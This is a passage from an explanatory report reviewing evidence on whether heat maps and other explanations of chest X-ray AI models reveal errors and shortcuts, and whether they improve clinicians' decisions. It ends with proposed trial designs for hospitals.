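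Evidence that explanations reveal shortcuts isn't evidence that they reveal wrong predictions, or vice versa. A model can mistake an old scar for pneumonia without using any shortcut, and a model that relies on a shortcut such as a marker can still be right about most patients at the hospital where it was trained.

### Testing the maps at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps reveal individual errors, especially after a model moves to a new hospital. They trained two networks, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the US. They then ran both on 21,834 other films from the same centre, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each film for up to 12 findings, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings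 they flagged were wrong, depending on the network and site.

No one could inspect that many maps by eye, so the researchers calculated a number for each one, called anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's heat inside the chest ÷ share of the film that the chest covers

If the chest covers half the film and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the film gives an enrichment of 1, and a value below 1 means the heat lies disproportionately outside the chest.

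DenseNet's wrong and correct flags had similar enrichment, whereas wrong flags would have had lower enrichment if the maps revealed errors in this way. The typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both kinds of flag at all three sites. About half or more of DenseNet's flags were wrong, but fewer than 3% of all its flags had an enrichment below 1. A doctor who relied on maps centred outside the chest to spot errors would therefore have caught very few of them.

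The researchers also compared the maps with radiologists' markings of 520 findings on the Stanford films. Some radiologists had outlined the abnormal area, and others had marked the point that best represented it. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer.

Results varied widely between findings. DenseNet's maps located 96.4% of the enlarged hearts that radiologists had marked at the NIH, but only 5.3% of the cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. The comparison with radiologists doesn't show how well maps locate pneumonia, because the Stanford outlines don't cover it.

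### Maps compared with confidence scores

Chapagai and colleagues also tested error detection directly, because a map in the wrong place doesn't prove that a flag is wrong. They calculated one AUROC for how well enrichment ranked correct flags above wrong ones and another for how well confidence did, defining confidence as how far the score was above the threshold.

The last column of the table shows what the map added to a detector that already used the model's confidence and the change in its score when the film was mirrored. The researchers set the detector's weights on half of the NIH test patients and used the same weights for the other sites, much as a vendor would fix them before selling a product.

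| Network and site | Map alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Adding the map never improved detection by more than 0.011, even allowing for sampling error. Confidence was only a modest guide, but keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

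The likely reason is that the evidence behind a confident false flag usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

In Hanoi, adding the map made DenseNet's error detector worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector treated concentration as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were more common among correct flags, so the same rule was misleading. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal between the two sites.

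Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose a network's flags for enlarged hearts are usually right and have concentrated maps, while its flags for scarring are often wrong and have diffuse maps. Enrichment would seem to identify errors even if it couldn't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at single findings, using DenseNet's enrichment to separate right flags from wrong ones was typically close to guessing at both the NIH and Hanoi.

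Recalculating the detector's weights with local labels didn't help it find wrong flags either, but it improved detection of missed findings at the new hospitals by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and site. A hospital would need its own labelled films to do this, and Chapagai and colleagues think such films are better used to reset thresholds and recalibrate scores.

### Failed thresholds and the results for pneumonia

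Both networks still ranked films fairly well at the new hospitals. DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. But the thresholds chosen at the NIH failed badly. At Stanford, DenseNet's AUROC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was still 0.83, but its sensitivity was under 1%, compared with 42% at the NIH, and the transformer detected no oedema.

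Pneumonia was one of the harder findings, with an AUROC at the NIH of 0.785 for DenseNet and 0.780 for the transformer. In Hanoi, 246 films showed pneumonia, but DenseNet flagged only 26 films for it and the transformer 54. Even if every flag had been correct, DenseNet would have missed 89% of the cases and the transformer 78%. At the NIH, the same thresholds had flagged more films for pneumonia than were labelled with it.

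DenseNet's maps did not reveal this failure. The typical enrichment for its pneumonia flags was 1.74 at the NIH and 1.77 in Hanoi, a difference chance could easily explain.

The transformer's Grad-CAM maps for pneumonia had a typical enrichment of 0.61 at the NIH and 0.46 in Hanoi, so they disproportionately highlighted areas outside the chest. Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly, so the researchers relied more on LIME and SHAP for that network. Stanford had only 19 films with pneumonia, too few for a useful comparison.

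Some flags that the study counted as wrong in the NIH data were probably right, because software had taken those labels from radiologists' reports. The labels at the other sites came from panels of radiologists. The researchers also didn't test the maps with readers. Enrichment shows only whether the heat lies in the chest, while a radiologist can check whether it lies over a real patch. The results are strong evidence against treating heat over the lungs as reassurance, but they don't measure how many errors a radiologist would catch by comparing the map with the film.

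### How researchers caught a pneumonia model using the hospital

Heat maps have a better reputation for exposing shortcuts, partly because of two well-known studies of chest X-rays. In both studies, researchers first saw signs of a problem when they tested on X-rays from another hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports on a network trained on films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It was also lower than 0.931 on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

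Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films. A model could therefore rank the combined films well by giving higher scores to those from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from both hospitals. This showed that the films contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model had used it. The researchers then put together training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

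When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on films from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

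Heat maps played a small part. Those drawn for the network that identified hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. An auditor who saw only these examples might have decided to crop out the token. But when the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 squares, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average. Cropping out the token would therefore have left the shortcut almost intact.

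### How researchers exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Maps were more useful in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Early in the pandemic, many developers trained models on films of COVID-19 patients from one source and films of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the films, then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a model, and it lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spain. Simpler networks and stricter labels didn't eliminate this loss.

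The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the film and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a network to make films from patients without COVID-19 look like films from patients with it, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

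These results suggested possible shortcuts, which the team tested by editing films. They swapped the markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the film with COVID-19 and rose by a factor of about a million for the one without. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another film also raised the odds far more than moving random patches did.

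The tests in Spain showed that something was wrong, the maps and altered films suggested what it might be, and the swaps confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such models, because outside tests can miss some shortcuts. For instance, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, and the difference was similar in both collections. A model that relied on patient position could do well on both collections without having learned much about the disease.

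This is a good argument against relying only on accuracy on outside data. It is a weaker argument for requiring a map with every flag, because the researchers used their maps to investigate the model before anyone used it to treat patients. They also needed the edited films to find out whether the highlighted features mattered.

### Shortcuts that maps don't make clear

Later work tested models by removing the part of the film that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs in films from a Spanish hospital and trained networks on what was left. The networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. A radiology resident who looked at films with the lungs blacked out found only 2 of the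 35 conditions present.

Networks trained on complete films also did better on films without lungs than on films showing only the lungs. Real signs of disease just outside the lung outline may explain some of this, because performance improved when the researchers left a wider border. Still, the results are hard to explain unless the networks used something other than the disease.

Sourget and colleagues made SHAP maps to find out what the networks were using. For enlarged hearts, some maps highlighted a pacemaker, which people could recognise as a shortcut. On X-rays without the lungs, others highlighted areas at the edge where no one could see anything relevant. The eye photographs gave an example of the interpretability gap. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, but further tests suggested that the networks might be using the size of the disc, which isn't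 a sign of glaucoma by itself.

Some shortcuts, such as contrast, affect the whole film, so a bright area on a heat map would show them poorly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to detect specific image properties, such as sharpness and contrast, and tested whether these could separate COVID-19 films from the rest. They could in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections put together by medical professionals.

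Comparing groups of patients can also reveal shortcuts without a map. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 in patients with chest drains and 0.770 in those without. The model built on MedCLIP had a much smaller gap (0.840 against 0.812). But this comparison depends on knowing who has a drain, and three of five films the researchers inspected contained a drain despite being labeled as having none.

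### When nobody knows what to look for

Maps have exposed some visible shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues present one film that was wrongly diagnosed as pneumothorax, in which the maps from four methods all pointed to a chest tube. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) used a related method that ranks visual concepts by their importance to a model. To separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, the model relied heavily on a concept that matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

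Anyone who knows chest X-rays would suspect a model of using tubes and wires as shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test what happens when no one suspects them. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age would learn to use the tag. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time. For the normal comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

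Maps could reveal the tag if the investigators knew about it and chose images that contained it. If they looked only at images without the tag, the maps didn't reliably separate the faulty networks from the normal ones. A blurred background was harder to detect even when the investigators knew about it. Maps could also make a normal network falsely appear to rely on a planted feature.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was fit to use. Those who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts didn't detect them with any of the three types of explanation. Among those who had been warned, the only type that helped was the one that measured how much the model depended on a concept someone had named in advance, and it helped only with visible shortcuts.

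*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and concluded that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, so the question is still open for explanation methods in general. The experiment with 200 people is more relevant to a hospital, however, because someone there has to notice the problem.

This makes it risky to infer from ordinary explanation maps that a model has no shortcuts. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven explanation methods to chest X-rays with confirmed disease and concluded that the model relied on relevant anatomy, not quirks of the dataset. But films that show visible disease are the most likely to produce sensible maps. The paper also found that maps for pneumonia spread into areas affected by other diseases.

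Auditors can learn more by combining many heat maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect fluid around the lung using films in which nearly all patients with fluid were one sex and nearly all those without it were the other. They divided each map into squares, ranked the squares by heat, and combined the rankings from 1,000 films. They then compared the combined ranking with the rankings from a network that predicted sex, after allowing for what both shared with a fluid detector trained on balanced data.

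The correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced, so the combined maps tracked the shortcut. But the auditor has to name the suspected feature and train two more networks on suitable data, which a hospital buying a finished product usually can't do. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that audits based on maps can miss shortcuts that vary in position from film to film or appear in only some films.

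*RoentMod* (2025) points out that reviewing maps by hand is also slow, and instead makes edited X-rays and checks how a model's output responds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) sets up an AI model to do part of the reviewing. The AI model looks at the films that most strongly activate one of a network's internal features, and rates whether the feature reflects pneumothorax or something irrelevant. Its instructions mention the chest drain, so this method also starts from a shortcut that was already suspected.

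### Scrambling the model's weights

Before a hospital uses a saliency map for any of these purposes, it needs to know that the map depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simple test. Testers make a map for an image using the trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and make a new map for the same image. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

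The researchers randomized the network's weights one layer at a time, starting near the output. Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, outlines of the ribs and heart could be mistaken for a careful explanation.

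In a second version of the test, testers train one network on the correct labels and another on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If both networks produce the same map for a film, the map can't reflect any real connection between the film and the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging the results by eye, because some maps still showed the outline of a bird with much of the network randomised.

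A board can reasonably reject a heat map that fails the weight-scrambling test, but passing shows only that the map depends on the trained weights. A network that had learned to recognise a hospital's marker would also pass, because scrambling its weights would destroy that ability and change the map. Chapagai and colleagues' two networks both passed. After the researchers scrambled only DenseNet's last layer, the correlation between its original and new maps was 0.03, yet the original maps were almost useless for finding wrong flags.

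The result can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed tasks, and Guided Backpropagation passed. It notes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would look like. A vendor that reports a pass should therefore say which network, films and task it used.

### An experiment that could settle the question

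Researchers could test whether maps expose shortcuts by repeating the planted-shortcut experiment with pneumonia models and the people who would audit them. They would train some models on films with a planted shortcut, such as a small marker or a slight change in contrast, and others on films without one. They would then add the shortcut to new films to confirm which models relied on it.

Radiologists and hospital scientists would then audit the models without knowing which were faulty. One randomly chosen group would receive the films, scores and heat maps, and another would receive only the films and scores. A third would receive error rates for different hospitals, machines and patient groups instead of the maps. The researchers would count how many faulty models each group caught and how many sound ones it rejected. If the group with maps caught more faulty models than the group with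 error rates, without rejecting more sound ones, boards would have good reason to ask for maps in an audit.

Testing whether heat maps reveal individual errors needs a different design. At a hospital whose films weren't used to develop the model, radiologists would review flagged films with the confidence score, and a random half of the films would also have a heat map. CT scans or an expert panel would establish which flags were wrong. The main result would be the share of wrong flags that radiologists rejected, along with the share of correct flags they rejected.

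If radiologists without maps rejected half of the wrong flags, the study would need about 390 wrong flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with maps. The invented hospital has 1,425 wrong flags a year, so it could collect enough in six or seven months. The study would need more flags if each radiologist reviewed many films, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

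## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Even if a heat map alone can't distinguish right flags from wrong ones, it might help a doctor who also knows the patient's symptoms and blood results. It might also make the doctor more willing to follow a wrong flag. Researchers have tested both possibilities by giving clinicians cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and varying the accompanying explanation.

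### Trust and accuracy are different results

A board reading a study of explanations needs to know what the researchers measured. Some studies measured trust, meaning how willing clinicians are to rely on the software, usually with a questionnaire. Others measured how accurate clinicians are when the software is right, which shows whether an explanation helps them accept good advice. Fewer measured how accurate they are when the software is wrong, which shows whether an explanation helps them reject bad advice. An explanation can raise trust and help clinicians accept good advice while making bad advice harder to reject.

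Rosenbacke (2025) reviewed studies of clinicians' trust and found that clinicians trusted AI more when it came with explanations, but could also come to rely on it too much. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Participants gave the highest ratings to a box around the finding combined with a written report, but even with this format, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Each format came with only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis, so differences between formats may reflect differences between the X-rays.

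*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 19.8% of those with wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

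This comparison doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision. The table uses invented figures to show what a hospital might find if its doctors did this for 400 films.

| AI advice | Films | Doctor right at first | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Doctor right at the end |
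|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 210 | 48 | 3 | 255 |
| Wrong | 100 | 70 | 4 | 24 | 50 |

Overall accuracy rose from 70% to 76% with the software, but when its advice was wrong, doctors abandoned 24 of the 70 diagnoses they had initially got right. A vendor that reported only overall accuracy would leave out these errors.

Asking doctors for a decision before they see the model's flag can itself reduce automation bias. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software for scoring sleep recordings, cites an experiment in which people often followed wrong suggestions unless the program made them stop and think. A hospital that tested its doctors this way, but showed them the flag first in everyday care, would probably underestimate their automation bias.

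Researchers also need to record what clinicians do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and chose what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the doctors had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A doctor might likewise report that a film shows no pneumonia but prescribe antibiotics because the model flagged it.

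In the experiment with 259 clinicians described earlier, Jabbour and colleagues also found that wrong predictions raised the rate of unnecessary treatment from 40% to 55% and the rate of missed treatment by 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The clinicians saw the model's scores without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped.

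### Heat maps that pointed outside the lungs

An earlier experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, published in JAMA in 2023, did test explanations. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The survey presented nine patients with acute respiratory failure, giving each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were causing the respiratory failure.

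The clinicians worked through two cases without AI to establish their normal accuracy, then six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with all six predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

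The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told MDedge that the researchers considered the fault obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

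| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the predictions. The heat maps added only 1.5 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. A vendor who quotes the full gain as evidence for heat maps would be overstating their effect.

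With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm. Clinicians with heat maps were still much less accurate than they had been without AI. The biased predictions mostly reduced specificity, which could lead to unnecessary antibiotics for patients without pneumonia.

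Clinicians did not reliably distrust the predictions even when the maps pointed well outside the lungs, which should have given them a clear reason to. The maps would probably give less warning in everyday use, since Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps for wrong flags usually lie over the chest.

The participants weren't radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. But emergency and ward doctors often have to act on an X-ray before a radiologist has read it, so a hospital can't assume that everyone who sees a heat map will be an expert. The participants were also younger than clinicians in general, and they answered an online survey, where a wrong diagnosis couldn't harm anyone.

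### Marked regions and example images

The format of an explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* discusses a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, who gave 220 US physicians eight chest X-ray cases each. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. They looked at each X-ray first, then saw advice from a supposed AI assistant called ChestAId, and could accept, change or reject it. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

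One group saw a box around the part of the film that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical film of the suggested disease beside the patient's film, similar to the explanation a prototype model might produce. The table shows how often the physicians reached the right diagnosis.

| Advice | Box around the region | Typical example film |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

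Physicians who saw boxes were clearly more accurate than those who did not when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups were usually wrong, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. The advice strongly affected how physicians read one normal film. Those given correct advice were right in 151 of 164 readings, while those told it showed pneumonia were right in only 17 of 56.

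Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification". They calculated how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the advice, then divided by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores roughly 10, and one who does so after 40 seconds scores roughly 2.5. Quick rejection gives a negative score.

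Physicians scored higher for quick agreement with the advice when it came with boxes than with example films, even if the advice was wrong. A high score doesn't prove that a physician failed to check the advice, because someone who has already spotted the problem on the film can agree quickly for good reasons. But that can't explain quick agreement with wrong advice. The physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either format, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have detected the difference in their behaviour.

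These results don't show whether either format is better than no explanation, because every physician saw an explanation. Three radiologists, rather than an AI, drew the boxes and chose the example films, and they drew tighter boxes when the supposed AI was more confident. Real heat maps are less precise, as Chapagai and colleagues found by comparing them with radiologists' outlines, so the experiment is better evidence about well-placed boxes than about Grad-CAM.

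*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts didn't benefit significantly. The AI advice in that experiment was correct, so the result can't show whether explanations would protect inexperienced doctors from wrong advice. Prinster and colleagues found that boxes beat example films for radiologists only when the AI reported low confidence, and for other physicians only when it reported high confidence. A hospital should therefore test an explanation on the staff who will use it.

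The benefit of an explanation also depends on how often the advice is right. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, then:

overall accuracy = p × accuracy with right advice + (1 − p) × accuracy with wrong advice

In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases (p = 75%), so the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with boxes and 71% with example films. At the invented hospital, only 24% of the flags are right. If clinicians there were as accurate as those in the experiment, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, overall accuracy would be about 40% with either format, and boxes would have no advantage.

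Doctors would probably learn to doubt software that was usually wrong, so their accuracy might well be higher than calculated. The calculation still shows why a board can't assume that a benefit measured with mostly correct advice will hold when most flags are false.

### Step-by-step reasons

Written explanations have produced more encouraging results. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

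The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. A list of five diagnoses improved accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

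Only the 7.2-point gain is evidence about the explanation, because the larger figure includes the benefit of receiving a diagnosis at all. Even the smaller gain may have another cause, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference of one case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if everyone who saw the right answer accepted it and everyone who saw the wrong one was misled.

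Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether its diagnosis and explanation were right. Step-by-step reasoning was still associated with better results, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. Second, they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

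The researchers point out that the second analysis leaves out cases in which AI support made a bigger difference. But it tests the explanation more directly, because all the groups received equally good advice. It included fewer cases, so it may have missed a real effect. The original estimate was already imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasons worked by helping radiologists check GPT-4's advice. This holds when the reasons are compared with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's top diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if they saw the list, 30.4% if they saw the reasons, and 30.6% if they saw only a diagnosis. So compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasons seem to have helped radiologists more in accepting right answers than in rejecting wrong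 ones.

The result might not carry over to pneumonia screening. A radiologist solving a quiz has to find one disease among many, and written reasons can suggest one they hadn't considered. Someone reading a flagged X-ray already knows that the suspected disease is pneumonia. Every quiz patient also had something to diagnose, whereas 95% of the patients at the invented hospital don't have pneumonia.

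GPT-4 also wrote out its reasons while working toward its diagnosis, whereas a separate language model would usually have to write them for a pneumonia model. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that even when the same model makes the diagnosis and writes the reasons, those reasons may not match how it reached its answer.

### How strong the evidence is as a whole

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI results on medical images. Twenty of the studies used X-rays. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers considered just eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

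The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
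| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians told researchers that they viewed explanations favorably. But only six studies directly tested safety, the outcome that matters most for a doctor facing a false flag, and only two of those found a benefit.

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate what explanations achieve, because some studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The reviewers list this as a positive result, but the predictions alone had already raised accuracy to 87.7%, and the remaining 0.8 percentage points could be chance. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heat maps, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

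Other careful studies of heat maps were also disappointing. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detail to the explanation made it harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists that they left out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice about mammograms.

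One possible reason is that doctors don't look harder at an explanation when they most need to. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which physicians in a simulated intensive care unit assessed six patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and decided on fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

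Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, and in explanations based on named medical findings. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. In one study, 16 clinicians improved their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% after seeing similar cases. In another, ten clinicians did better when the software presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis.

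These studies are small. In the strongest one on examples, the 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another kind of heat map, but they had no medical expertise, so their preferences are a poor guide to what doctors would do. There is also evidence against using examples. Six clinicians who saw prototypes and scores for named features became more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. In Prinster and colleagues' much larger experiment, example films led to lower accuracy than boxes when the advice was right.

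There is even less evidence for explanations based on named findings. Ten radiologists rated heat maps of prostate scans poorly, while seven radiologists in a different study liked explanations based on named findings and scored the scans more accurately with them. The studies used different designs, so the format may not be the only reason their results differ. A board could reasonably ask for a trial of these formats, but it doesn't yet have good grounds for requiring a particular format.

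Only four of the 51 studies took place during real or nearly real patient care. The reviewers found no study that measured whether patients did better or that followed clinicians over time. Over time, clinicians might learn which explanations to ignore, or they might stop looking at the explanations.

### A trial in real care

A randomised trial could test whether explanations improve doctors' decisions by assigning doctors to three groups. One group would work without the software's results, one would see flags and confidence scores, and one would also see an explanation for each flag. Randomising doctors rather than patients would prevent a doctor from applying what they learned from explanations in one case to later cases without them.

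The software would process every film in all three groups, including the group whose doctors don't see its results. Researchers could then look separately at correct and wrong predictions, and compare what happened to patients whose doctors saw the prediction with what happened to those whose doctors didn't. They couldn't plant wrong predictions, as they could in a survey, because that might harm patients, so they would have to wait for the software to make mistakes.

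A panel of specialists would use later scans, laboratory results and the course of the illness to decide who had pneumonia, without knowing the software's result or which group the doctor was in. The main outcomes would be the share of patients without pneumonia who received antibiotics for it and the share of patients with pneumonia who were treated late or not at all. The researchers would report both separately for cases the software got right and cases it got wrong. They would also compare deaths, length of stay and the time doctors spent on each film.

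Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of patients with a false flag receive unnecessary antibiotics and explanations reduced this to 15%, the trial would need about 900 false flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented hospital has 1,425 false flags a year, so filling three groups would take nearly two years.

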